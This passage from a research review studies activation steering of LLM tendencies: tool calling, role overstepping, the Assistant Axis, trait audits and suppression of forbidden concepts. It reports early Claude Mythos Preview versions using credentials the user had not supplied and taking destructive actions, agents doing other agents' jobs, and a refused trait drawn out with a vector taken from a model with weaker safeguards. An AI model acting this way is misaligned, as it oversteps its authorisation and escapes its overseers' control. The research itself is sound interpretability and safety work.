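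The vector controlled whether Qwen3-4B called a tool more than it controlled which tool the model chose. With steering, at least 90% of the model's calls for each kind of question still went to the suitable tool. The vector also worked on six tools that weren't used to make it, and it suppressed calls to five of them more strongly than vectors made specifically for those tools did.

The extra searches were often useful. On questions about obscure facts, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 29% without searches to 56% with about 1.1 searches per question. When Chen and colleagues included better-known subjects, most of the extra searches still concerned obscure ones, which the model was less likely to know about. In Kaur and colleagues' terms, the vector increased initiative mainly where it was justified. Since Chen and colleagues applied the same change every time, the model must have combined the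 vector with other information about each question.

These studies mostly read the decision just before the first token of an answer, so models that reason first need a different approach. Chen and colleagues bypassed the reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) builds a tool-call vector from activations recorded before the first reasoning token and uses it as a proxy for the model's inclination to call a tool.

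### A default that requests hold back

Gong and colleagues used neutral requests to test whether "write" prompts the model to call a tool or "discuss" suppresses a call it would otherwise make. The average probability of a tool call was 85% after a neutral request and 0.4% after one that asked for analysis, so calling was the default and "discuss" suppressed it.

The default came mostly from the text that surrounds the request. An agent's prompt usually describes its role, lists its tools and gives a template for calling them. The model almost always called a tool when given the template alone, even for analysis requests, and almost never did without the template. The list of tools made the decision depend more on the request. The model made no calls in response to empty messages or unrelated questions, so the default applied only when there was a task to do.

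Gong and colleagues then looked for the source of the suppression using *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but split up what an MLP block adds to the residual stream. Most of the difference between the two kinds of prompt formed in layers 20 to 23. In those layers, features more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference as features more active on "write" prompts. Many of the analysis-prompt features pushed the activation away from a tool call, and one layer's features seemed to indicate that a tool was unnecessary.

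A toy example shows how this shapes the vector. Suppose the push towards a tool call is 5 for a neutral request, 6 for "write" and −4 for "discuss". The difference between "write" and "discuss" is 10, and "discuss" suppressing the call accounts for 9 of that. Subtracting the vector from a "write" prompt therefore mostly imitates the suppression from "discuss".

To test causation, Gong and colleagues switched off the five strongest suppressor features without changing the request. The model then called a tool on 25.5% of analysis prompts, up from none. These features therefore suppress some calls, but most analysis prompts still got a text answer, so much of the suppression must have other sources. Suppressive contributions also outweighed the rest in the six other models, by ratios of 1.30 to 3.26.

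Given this finding, researchers may be able to suppress a tendency to use tools by strengthening the features that normally restrain it, without weakening an urge to act. But the default depends on the prompt's template, so we may learn little from it about how models offer unrequested help in ordinary conversation.

### Adding, clamping and removing

If the projection onto the tool-call direction determines whether a model calls a tool, setting it to a chosen value should control the decision. Chen and colleagues tested this by *clamping*, which gives every activation the same projection c:

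h → h + (c − h · r)r

Here r is the direction scaled to length 1. Removal is the special case in which c = 0. They chose values of c relative to each model's normal projections, with these results:

| Projection | Tool calls, Qwen3-4B | Tool calls, Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Not changed | 5% | 37% |
| Two standard deviations below average | 1% | 1% |
| Average | 3% | 61% |
| Two standard deviations above average | 11% | 100% |
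| Three standard deviations above average | 16% | 100% |
| Zero (removal) | 11% | 90% |

Clamping gave full control over Gemma but little over Qwen, even though adding the vector had raised Qwen's rate to 82%. Chen and colleagues suggest that clamping erases useful differences between questions, while adding a vector preserves those differences because it shifts every projection equally. The size of the change may also matter. If the vector were 2.5 standard deviations long, adding it twice would move the average projection by 5 standard deviations, well beyond the highest value they tried for clamping. A fair comparison would have both methods move the activations equally far.

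Removing the direction made tool calls more common in both models. Without intervention, the models' projections onto it were mostly negative, so setting those projections to zero moved the models towards a tool call.

The July study shows why the rate of tool calls is not enough to judge either method. On mathematics problems, steering reduced Llama-3.1-8B's calls from 1.93 to 0.35 per problem, while its accuracy fell only from 51.0% to 48.3%, so most of the calls had been unnecessary. In another test, where the model had to ask about details the user had left out, steering cut its average number of calls from 3.77 to 1.32, and its score for summarising what the user wanted fell from 70.2 to 55.2. Removing the direction raised the number of calls to 4.20, but the score still fell, to 59.3, so some of the loss may come from disturbing the model rather than from asking too little.

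The same study also found that accurate detection did not guarantee effective control in the larger Llama-3.1-70B. A probe distinguished code steps from reasoning steps perfectly, but steering along its direction still left 1.235 calls per mathematics problem. Steering along the difference in means, which was nearly perpendicular to the activations at tool steps, reduced calls to 0.235.

### Exceeding a role or an authorisation

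An agent can also exceed its scope by doing another agent's job. In a team of agents that write software together, for example, a reviewer may rewrite the code when its role is only to comment on it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, tried to reduce this by steering. They compared activations with and without each role's instructions to obtain a vector, v. They also trained a probe to estimate the probability p that an agent was overstepping its role. At every token, they changed the activation as follows:

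h → h + αpv

The steering therefore grew stronger as overstepping became more likely. With Qwen2.5-7B, steering reduced the share of software projects in which any agent overstepped its role from 42.67% to 7.75%, while adding examples of good and bad behaviour to the prompt reduced it only to 25.92%. In a different system using Llama-3.1-8B, steering reduced the rate from 25.33% to 7.83%. Software quality also improved by 10% to 11%, so the agents weren't just doing less.

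The vector represents a role's instructions, and strengthening it is a bit like repeating them more forcefully. Yang and colleagues did not look for a single overstepping direction shared by all roles. They also trained their probes on complete replies, so the probes may partly have detected text that belonged to another role. Still, the result suggests that an instruction can be present in the activations but too weak to control what an agent does.

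In more serious cases, a model has taken destructive or unauthorised actions while pursuing a user's goal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the SAE features that were active when early versions of the model did this. In one coding session, the model lacked the credentials for a task and searched for some that the user hadn't given it. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active, along with others for persisting after failure, trying a fallback and finding a reward. The researchers speculate that the drive to finish the task outweighed the assessment of risk.

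In another session, features for policy violations and secrecy were active, although the text mentioned neither. The researchers also used a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. These descriptions, which can include invented details, presented the action as legitimate. A model may therefore represent an action as breaking a rule without representing it as wrong. Kaur and colleagues similarly distinguish acting from being justified in acting.

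To test what caused destructive actions, Anthropic cut off real coding sessions just before such an action and had the model continue each one many times. Longer deliberation generally made the action less likely, apparently because it drew attention to the risks. The researchers then steered the model with emotion vectors (see the section on sycophancy). Vectors for positive emotions had become more active leading up to destructive actions, and adding them made those actions more likely. Adding vectors for negative emotions, or persona vectors for rigorous or systematic thinking, made those actions less likely.

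These vectors presumably affect much else, so they are not a direction for overeagerness specifically. Subtracting positive emotion also made replies harsher in the sycophancy experiments. Many of the aggressive behaviours were already present in the pretrained model, though some increased during post-training. The researchers traced some of the behaviours to training examples that rewarded those actions, but had trouble finding a more general internal cause.

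Strengthening features for "transgressive actions" made the model more likely to carry out the action in some contexts, but in others it made the transgression more prominent, and the model became cautious or refused. Suppose a feature raises the probability of a destructive action from 20% to 40% in half of all contexts and lowers it from 40% to 20% in the other half. The average stays at 30%, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the feature had no effect. Subtracting it everywhere would prevent some destructive actions and cause others, even though the feature correctly indicates that the action is a transgression.

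## Default traits and the assistant persona

Verbosity, caution, proactivity and the other tendencies could each have their own direction, or they could all be traits of one character that the model plays. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue for the second view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters as it learns to predict text, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

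If one direction represents the whole character, moving the activations away from it should weaken all the character's tendencies at once, whereas separate tendencies can each change without changing the others.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for a direction of this kind in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers drew up 275 roles, from editor and lawyer to ghost and hive. For each role, the model gave 1,200 replies, answering 240 questions under each of five system prompts. A judge model identified the replies in which the model took on the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over all the tokens in those replies, keeping separate averages for replies in which the model fully became the character and replies in which it still called itself an AI.

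The model also answered the same questions as itself. The axis is the difference

a = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average of the fully role-playing vectors)

This subtraction would produce a vector no matter what the model represented. Better evidence comes from principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. Lu and colleagues applied it to the role vectors alone. The first component ran from roles such as bard, ghost and trickster to roles such as evaluator, analyst and consultant, and the default assistant was almost at the evaluator end. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are 0 and 1, the default assistant was 0.03 from the nearer end of the first component and 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine. The axis and the first component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the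 middle layer of each model.

The choice of roles affects this result, because a list with so many fantastical characters will tend to produce a component that separates the fantastical from the mundane. The default assistant's position at one extreme, next to reviewers and consultants, is still informative.

The axis probably exists before post-training. When the researchers steered two pretrained models towards the assistant end and had them continue "My job is to", the models described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, more often and a religious calling less often. The axis may therefore represent helpful professionals in general, and post-training may add associations such as being an AI.

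### Steering and capping

Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to abandon their identity. When Qwen was playing a debugger and a user asked its name, it normally answered "Qwen", but with steering it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

This makes the axis a poor tool for suppressing a single tendency. For example, a user may want the same assistant with shorter replies, but steering away from the assistant end of the axis produces a different character, often one with a florid style.

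Lu and colleagues also steered models towards the assistant end, using 1,100 prompts that paired a harmful persona with a harmful question. Without steering, 65.3% to 88.5% of the replies were harmful, depending on the model. Steering reduced that share substantially, while refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. Usually the model engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

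A gentler intervention, *activation capping*, changes only activations whose projection onto the axis falls below a floor τ. With r as the axis scaled to length 1,

h → h − min(h · r − τ, 0) r

For example, if r = (1, 0) and τ = 2, the activation (0.5, 3) becomes (2, 3), while (4, 3) stays the same. The researchers set the floor near the default assistant's average projection and applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to the persona prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and the floor using these tests, so the benefit may be smaller on new prompts. Capping keeps a model in its default character rather than suppressing its defaults.

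### Drift in long conversations

Lu and colleagues tested whether models leave the assistant end by themselves by having other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The projection stayed in the assistant's range when the user wanted help with code, and mostly stayed there when the user wanted help with writing. It fell much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

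The projection depended mainly on what the user had just said, although "drift" suggests a gradual slide. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the projection of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the projection had moved since the previous reply. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation tended to bring the model back toward the assistant persona.

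*ContextEcho* (2026) reports that some models drift substantially in long coding sessions, while one hardly changes. It measured drift in the models' behaviour, and its sessions were much longer, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

One of Lu and colleagues' examples bears directly on whether these traits belong to a single character. A simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. As the projection fell away from the assistant end, the model hedged less and became more sycophantic, eventually telling the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers replayed the conversation with capping, the model hedged again.

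Other characters may instead reduce sycophancy. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues reduced it by steering away from the usual assistant towards sceptical roles. Predicting a tendency therefore requires knowing which character the model is steered towards, as well as how far that character is from the assistant. Similarly, Lu and colleagues found that the roles of angel and demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

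### The persona in other languages

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the axis in Qwen3-32B separately for each of 31 languages, using translated prompts for 30 roles and 50 questions. Cosine similarity to the English axis averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

Sampling noise explains little of this. Two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969, and two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. If the two languages shared one true direction and differed only through independent noise, the expected similarity between them would be about

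√(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.93

Languages with more text on the web generally had axes closer to the English one. Chinese was an exception, with a similarity of only 0.621. Nobody checked the translations by hand, so poor translation could account for part of the gap in languages with little text.

The differences between languages matter more for capping than for steering. In all 30 other languages, the default assistant's average projection was below the floor calibrated in English, so capping at that floor would change even ordinary replies. When Yoo and colleagues steered away from the assistant, using a language's own axis raised the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points more than using the English axis. As with refusal, vectors pointing in quite different directions can have similar effects.

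Wang, Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that refusal directions were roughly parallel across languages. If refusal were just one part of the persona, we would expect its direction to vary about as much as the persona's. The two studies used different models and methods, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### One character with several traits

Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with 240 traits in place of roles. The first component again looked assistant-like, running from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant and impulsive. In Gemma, the second component ran from "concise" and "efficient" to "proactive", "curious" and "generous", so verbosity and proactivity might go together in this model. Because principal components are perpendicular, Gemma can be more or less concise or proactive without much change along the assistant-like component. But the researchers interpreted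 the components by reading lists of traits, and this contrast did not define the second component in Qwen or Llama.

Work on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) is also evidence for several directions. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) finds nearly perpendicular directions for the five traits and argues against a single global direction. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.09 between trait vectors in Llama-3.1-8B. The conscientiousness vector there points away from refusal, even though conscientiousness is one of the most assistant-like traits.

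Particular traits can be strongly linked even when the average similarity between trait vectors is low. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.60 between the vectors for nervousness and carelessness, although steering towards nervousness affected carelessness less than it affected nervousness. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that forcing all the trait vectors to be perpendicular made steering much weaker. The traits probably share some structure that steering relies on.

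The Assistant Axis is best understood as a summary of this structure. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar contrast only to measure how assistant-like a model's state is, and finds individual SAE features that move the model along that scale. Several mechanisms can affect the same projection.

### The audit of 53 traits

Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b to see which ones the models show by default and which need steering. A judge model scored replies from 0 to 100 for each trait. B is the score without steering, and Δ is the average change in score across layers when the researchers added the trait's vector at a strength of 2.5, the highest they tried.

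| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Natural | B ≥ 70 and Δ ≤ 10 |
| Steerable | B < 70 and Δ ≥ 10, with scores tending to rise in at least one layer |
| Intractable | B < 70 and Δ ≤ 10, or no usable vector |

These are the numbers of steerable, natural and intractable traits, in that order:

| Group | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician talking to a patient (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
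| General (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Teacher of young children (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The general row for gpt-oss-20b omits "evil", which the model refused to demonstrate. Moving the cutoff for B to 65 or 75 changed no labels, but moving the cutoff for Δ to 5 or 15 changed up to ten labels in each model.

All nine agent traits were natural in both models, including autonomous, resourceful, opportunistic and curious. This may be weak evidence of how proactive the models are in practice, because they only described how they would handle a situation. "Autonomous", which includes taking the next step without prompting, and "collaborative", which includes asking for input, were both natural, but a model that acts has to choose whether to proceed or ask, as in Yap's experiments on the proposed agency axis.

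"Loquacious" was one of the three natural general traits in Qwen3-8B. Its definition covers long replies with many details and examples, but also over-explaining and wandering, so the label doesn't distinguish detailed replies from padded ones. "Sycophantic" was steerable in both models, which means both scored below 70 for it without steering.

It is unclear from the audit whether the clinician trait "risk-averse", which also covers referring patients elsewhere too readily, was steerable in every model. A psychologist who had not seen the steering results marked it and nine other clinician traits as undesirable. Zeng and colleagues write that all ten were steerable, as was "exploratory stance". That makes eleven steerable traits, but their totals give ten steerable and one intractable in each model. They add that the intractable trait differed between the models, so "risk-averse" must have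 been steerable in at least one.

The label "steerable" implies that the unsteered model was not strongly risk-averse. But Flathers, Noorily and colleagues found that most replies to mental-health questions recommended a professional. Both can be true, because a model can recommend a professional and still answer the question, which is less extreme than leaving the matter entirely to someone else.

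### Combining traits and recovering a missing direction

Zeng and colleagues then added two vectors at once, testing all 171 pairs of general traits in Qwen3-8B. They compared each trait's score with the best it had reached alone. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points. A pair was dominant if one trait scored at least 50 while the other lost more than 20 points, and destructive if both lost more than 20.

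| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

The researchers conclude that natural traits act as anchors, but the first two rows both depend on the same three natural traits. The researchers also added the natural trait's own vector each time, which reinforced the trait while they were testing whether it would persist. A test of suppression would add only a competing trait's vector.

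For the trait that gpt-oss-20b refused to demonstrate, the researchers computed a vector from a fine-tuned version with weaker safeguards. Adding this vector to the original model brought out the trait, though replies varied greatly. The model still refused sometimes. In those cases, its written reasoning began to move towards harmful content and then returned to the model's policies. "Intractable" can therefore mean that the usual method failed to find a direction, even though a usable one exists. The researchers don't claim that the recovered vector is the model's only direction for the trait.

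### Fifty behaviours and the inverted U

Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. Average trait scores out of 100 varied considerably by type of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as sycophancy and deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
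| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Their explanation is that steering can shift a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate someone. Most assistant tendencies are dispositions, so by this account steering should affect them.

The trait scores rose and then fell as steering grew stronger, peaking at different strengths for different behaviours. In a test with a vegan persona, the peak also depended on how many examples were used to build the vector. With more examples, the score kept rising at strengths where the score for a vector built from fewer examples had passed its peak.

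This complicates the audit's results, because Δ compares the unsteered score only with the score at the highest strength. Suppose a trait scores 75 without steering, 88 at a strength of 1 and 77 at 2.5. Its Δ is 2, so it counts as natural, even though steering at a strength of 1 raised it by 13 points.

### The ceiling effect

Zeng and colleagues conclude that default assistant behaviours "barely move" and that steering mainly brings out departures from them. For scores near 100, this is partly because the scale stops at 100. A trait that scores 92 without steering can gain at most 8 points, so it will be classed as natural no matter how strong its vector is.

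The same push can therefore have very different effects on two traits. Suppose a trait's score is 100σ(z), where σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and steering adds 2 to z or subtracts 2 from it:

| Unsteered score | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 99.3 (+4.3) | 72.0 (−23.0) |
| 20 | 64.9 (+44.9) | 3.3 (−16.7) |

Adding the vector barely raises the first trait's score, which is already near the ceiling, while the second trait looks highly steerable. But subtracting the vector makes the first trait lose more points. A small gain near the ceiling is therefore not evidence that a trait would resist suppression.

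The audit's labels also depend mostly on the unsteered score. Zeng and colleagues tested a shortcut that used only this score and a check for refusals. It gave the same label as the full procedure for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. They offer the shortcut as a way to save computing time, but this agreement also means that steering added little information about which traits were natural.

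Some traits counted as natural even though steering towards them lowered their scores, because the rule limits only how far a score can rise. In gpt-oss-20b, adding the vector for "humorous" lowered the humour score by 27.4 points, and adding the vector for "emotional containment" lowered that trait's score by 15.4. These drops may reflect poor vectors or general damage to the replies. The audit included no random vectors, which could have helped show whether they do.

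The researchers acknowledge that they did not test negative strengths systematically, so the audit measures amplification. The study by Bas and Novak, who used strengths from 1 to 20, also measures amplification. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) strengthened features related to refusal and left suppressing them for later work.

Other experiments, including those on reply length, show that steering can reduce default habits, but with drawbacks. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) subtracted a feature for checking an answer from several perspectives. The model then made such checks 9 times per response instead of 13, and its accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 46.7% to 43.3%.

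Suppression may also be harder than amplification for reasons unrelated to any ceiling. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), steering away from altruism had weaker and less consistent effects than steering towards it. Players became slightly more selfish at strengths down to −2, but below that they offered more money in two of the games. An experiment that tests only one negative strength could therefore make suppression appear to work or fail, depending on the strength chosen.

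### A test of suppression

To find out whether default traits resist suppression, researchers would need to compare them with other traits from the same starting point. In Qwen3-8B, for example, they could compare loquacity, a default trait, with sarcasm, which the model shows only when steered or prompted.

Researchers would first use prompts to lower both traits to about 30 out of 100, then measure how much of each vector is needed to raise its trait's score by 20 points. This would match the vectors' strength well away from either end of the scale. It would also test the ceiling explanation, because loquacity should rise readily from 30 if only the ceiling limited it before.

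Researchers would then start both traits at about 80, using a prompt to produce the sarcasm, and subtract the matched vectors. If loquacity fell much less than sarcasm, that would be evidence that loquacity is especially resistant to suppression. Because the prompt would keep encouraging sarcasm during the test, loquacity would be less likely to appear the more resistant trait.

The researchers would need to repeat this at several layers and at strengths from zero up to where the text becomes incoherent, using random vectors of the same length for comparison. They would also need to try removing each direction at every layer. If the model wrote too few terse replies to produce a good vector, they could compute one from a version fine-tuned to write tersely, much as Zeng and colleagues did for the trait they couldn't elicit.

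Researchers should not rely on judge scores alone. They can also measure verbosity by counting tokens and useful facts, and proactivity by counting unrequested actions in a setting with real tools, while checking that replies stay coherent and relevant.

The same experiment could test whether the tendencies belong to a single character. Researchers would subtract the Assistant Axis and then each tendency's own vector, measuring refusal, caution, sycophancy, verbosity and proactivity after each subtraction. If subtracting the axis lowered all five while the replies stayed coherent, that would favour a single character. If subtracting each vector lowered only its own tendency and subtracting the axis had mixed effects, that would favour separate directions.

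## What stays in the activations when a tendency is suppressed

When an assistant follows an instruction not to do something, its reply shows only that the instruction worked. It doesn't show what happened in the activations. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, give the example of a model that has to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives. There are at least three possibilities:

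| Possibility | In the activations | In the reply |
|---|---|---|
| The representation never forms | Nothing about knives | The sink, the oven and the table |
| It forms, and later layers block it | Knives are readable in some layers but don't affect the final choice of words | The sink, the oven and the table |
| It forms and leaks into other output | Knives are readable and affect the choice of other words | A chopping board and a pile of sliced onions |

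The last two can occur together, since a model may block the word "knife" and still write about chopping. The first two produce the same reply, so telling them apart requires examining the activations.

### Instructions not to think about a word

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The model wrote the same sentence both times, so any difference in the activations had to come from the instruction. Lindsey measured the cosine similarity between the activations on the copied sentence and a vector for the word, using vectors for other words as a baseline.

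All the models represented the word more strongly when instructed to think about it than when instructed not to, though most still represented it above the baseline in the second condition. The gap between the two conditions typically appeared in the second half of the layers and narrowed towards the end.

The baseline words didn't appear in the prompt, whereas "Don't think about aquariums" contains the word "aquariums". The remaining signal may therefore come from reading the word rather than from failed suppression. But reading the word doesn't explain the gap between the two instructions, because statements such as "I don't often think about aquariums" and their positive versions produced a much smaller gap or none.

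The prompt also told the model to write nothing except the sentence, so the word had to stay out of the reply under either instruction. In Claude Opus 4.1, the word's representation formed but returned to the baseline by the final layer, before it could affect the text. In the Claude 3 models, it was still above the baseline at that layer.

*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026) used a similar copying task and found that probes detect a concept far less reliably when the prompt tells a model not to think about it than when it tells the model to think about it.

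### Mentioned, forbidden and absent concepts

Ramnauth and Scassellati compared prompts that asked for a concept, forbade it or left it out, using 17 concepts that included white bears, weapons and fraud. Some prompts forbade the concept by name, and others by a description such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". For each concept, they trained probes to distinguish text about it from similar text without it, then applied the probes to Llama-3.1-8B's activations.

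These are the average probe scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, at the layers where forbidding a concept by name raised the score most:

| Activations averaged over | Layer | Absent | Forbidden by description | Forbidden by name | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens associated with the concept | 4 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| All tokens | 1 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Forbidden concepts score slightly higher than mentioned ones here, but the choice of layers favours the forbidden ones. Across the whole study, mentioned concepts were the easiest to recover, followed by forbidden ones, with absent ones far behind. The order was the same in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B when the prompts forbade a concept by describing it.

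The high scores in such early layers are weak evidence that a concept persists. The averages probably include the tokens of the instruction, so the probe may only detect that the model has read "white bear". The descriptions are also still about the animal, even though they avoid its name.

Activations at the last token alone are more informative. The signal there for a forbidden concept peaked within about the first four layers and then faded, while the signal for a mentioned concept stayed high. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the model represents the concept as it reads the instruction, and that later layers weaken the representation. This is the second possibility, though they did not test it by changing the activations.

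They also found slight leakage. After excluding replies that used a forbidden term, they found that the rest were closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than replies to prompts that left the concept out. The difference in similarity was 0.012, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.021. For example, when the prompt forbade any mention of self-harm, replies often turned to crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care. Some of this may be a sensible response to the prompt, because even a ban on mentioning self-harm suggests the subject is sensitive.

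### Whether suppression backfires

In psychology, *ironic rebound* is the finding that trying not to think of something, classically a white bear, can bring it to mind more often. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in language models. The researchers wrote prompts that named a topic and a forbidden word, such as "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep." They followed these with up to 1,024 tokens of other text and measured the probability that the next word would be the forbidden one.

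Their measure of rebound is

Δ = log₂ p(forbidden word after this much text) − average log₂ p(forbidden word after the longest texts)

The researchers use the longest 5% of texts as a baseline because the instruction should have little influence at that length. Δ was positive soon after the instruction in every model except GPT-OSS-20B, which showed little or no rebound. The researchers conclude that an instruction not to mention a word makes the word more likely.

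Ramnauth and Scassellati use a different standard, under which a full equivalent of the human effect requires a forbidden concept to be more recoverable than one the prompt asks for. They did not consistently find this.

The two results can both be true of the same model. Suppose the probability that the next word is "sheep" is as follows:

| Prompt | Probability of "sheep" |
|---|---|
| No mention of sheep | 0.1% |
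| "Do not mention sheep", 1,000 tokens ago | 0.1% |
| "Do not mention sheep", just now | 2% |
| "Include sheep", just now | 8% |

Mann and colleagues would compare the third row with the second and find a rebound of log₂(2/0.1), or about 4.3 bits. Ramnauth and Scassellati would compare the third row with the fourth and conclude that the prohibition worked, though incompletely. Words that have just appeared are often more likely to appear again, so "Include sheep" would also produce a positive Δ. Mann and colleagues' measure therefore can't distinguish the effect of prohibiting a word from the effect of having just mentioned it.

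*Semantic Gravity Wells* tests 2,500 prompts with and without an instruction forbidding their obvious one-word answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the instruction raised the probability of the forbidden word in 27.2% of the cases where the model went on to use it and 12.8% of the cases where it didn't. Overall, it did so in about 16% of prompts. Naming a word can therefore backfire, but usually it doesn't. In most failures, the instruction lowered the probability too little or hardly changed it.

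The same study shows where the blocking happens by converting the activations at each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. On questions where the model would have given the forbidden answer at least 80% of the time without the prohibition, the answer's first token had almost no probability until layer 22 of 28. When the model obeyed the prohibition, the probability rose until about layer 25 and then fell to a final value of 0.22, whereas it kept rising to 0.86 when the model disobeyed.

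When the model obeyed, replacing the last layer's activation with the one from the run without the prohibition raised the probability of the forbidden word by 0.38. This is causal evidence that the late activations carry the suppression. It fits the second possibility, in which the model begins to form the answer and then blocks it.

Different parts of the model have opposite effects on the forbidden token. In the last layer, the MLP block raised the token's logit by 9.7 when the model obeyed and 12.4 when it disobeyed, while attention lowered it by only 1.2 and 0.8. Similarly, Mann and colleagues found that some attention heads in Llama-3-8B made the forbidden word more likely and others made it less likely. Gong and colleagues found features that suppress tool calls, and these also work against a default.

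### Prohibitions and conflicting instructions

The activations may also represent the instruction to suppress the tendency. If the tendency returns, the model may no longer represent that instruction, or it may represent it without acting on it.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, trained an interpreter to read activations from the end of a reply and list the instructions in the prompt, including constraints and prohibitions. For Qwen3.5-9B, the interpreter recovered 76.7% of the instructions on average, and 2.0% of the items it listed had no support in the prompt or the reply.

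Some of this information comes from the reply's wording. When the researchers kept the reply the same but stopped its tokens from attending to the prompt, average recovery fell to 53.8%. A prohibition should be harder to infer from wording than a request, because obeying it means leaving something out. These scores combine prohibitions with other instructions, so they don't show whether it is.

The interpreter's list shows what the prompt asked for, whether or not the model did it. On one set of harmful prompts, Qwen never complied in 1,500 attempts, yet the interpreter recovered 61.5% of the harmful instructions.

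In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied contradictory instructions, such as a system prompt that requires JSON and a user request for plain prose. Every model they tested obeyed such instructions at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict, but Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts.

A probe on Llama's activations at the last prompt token predicted which of two conflicting instructions would win with 97% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the phrasing of the prompts reached 80%, so the activations added a good deal of information. But predicting the outcome doesn't show that the model still represented the losing instruction.

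Steering gives some evidence that it did. The researchers trained a probe on each of four conflicts, averaged the four probe directions, and added the result to the activations at layer 12. Among replies that remained coherent, compliance with the system prompt rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance only to 15.6%, so here too a direction that detected the outcome well did little to control it.

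The researchers tested each conflict in two arrangements, swapping which instruction was in the system prompt. Steering worked in both arrangements for bulleted versus numbered lists and for two different greetings. The same vector pushed the model toward whichever option the system prompt required, so that instruction must still have been available to the model. For JSON and verb tense, steering worked in only one arrangement, so the vector may simply have pushed the model toward one format or tense.

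### Bans that move a trait elsewhere

A ban can also act directly on the output. *Don't Say It!* compares three ways of forbidding words in the game Taboo: telling the model not to use them, blocking their tokens as it writes, and suppressing the matching concepts in its activations. Blocking tokens stops the model from writing the words but doesn't act on the concept behind them, so the model may still express the concept another way.

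In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested this with hidden traits. They gave a model a system prompt such as "You love ravens" and asked it to continue a list of numbers or symbols. Earlier work had shown that such lists carry traces of the trait, and that another model can acquire the trait by training on them. Kim and Choi looked for the character the model overused most at a given position, compared with the same model under a neutral prompt. They then banned that character at that position, generated new lists and repeated the comparison.

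Kim and Choi tested 16 traits in six formats and two models, for 192 combinations. In 131 of these, the model overused some character before any ban. Banning that character led the model to overuse another in 102 of the 131 (78%), and in none of 24 runs with neutral prompts. For example, a model whose prompt said it loved slugs overused 8 as the second digit. When they banned that, it overused 3 as the third digit, and then 8 as the third digit.

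They also banned whole sets of characters. With a model whose prompt said it loved snails, the trait changed form each time:

| Ban | What appeared instead | Share of list items |
|---|---|---|
| All digits | "Snail" | 1.9% |
| Digits and the name | Fragments such as "sna" | 2.6% |
| Digits, the name and its first three letters | Two-letter fragments such as "sn" | 2.4% |

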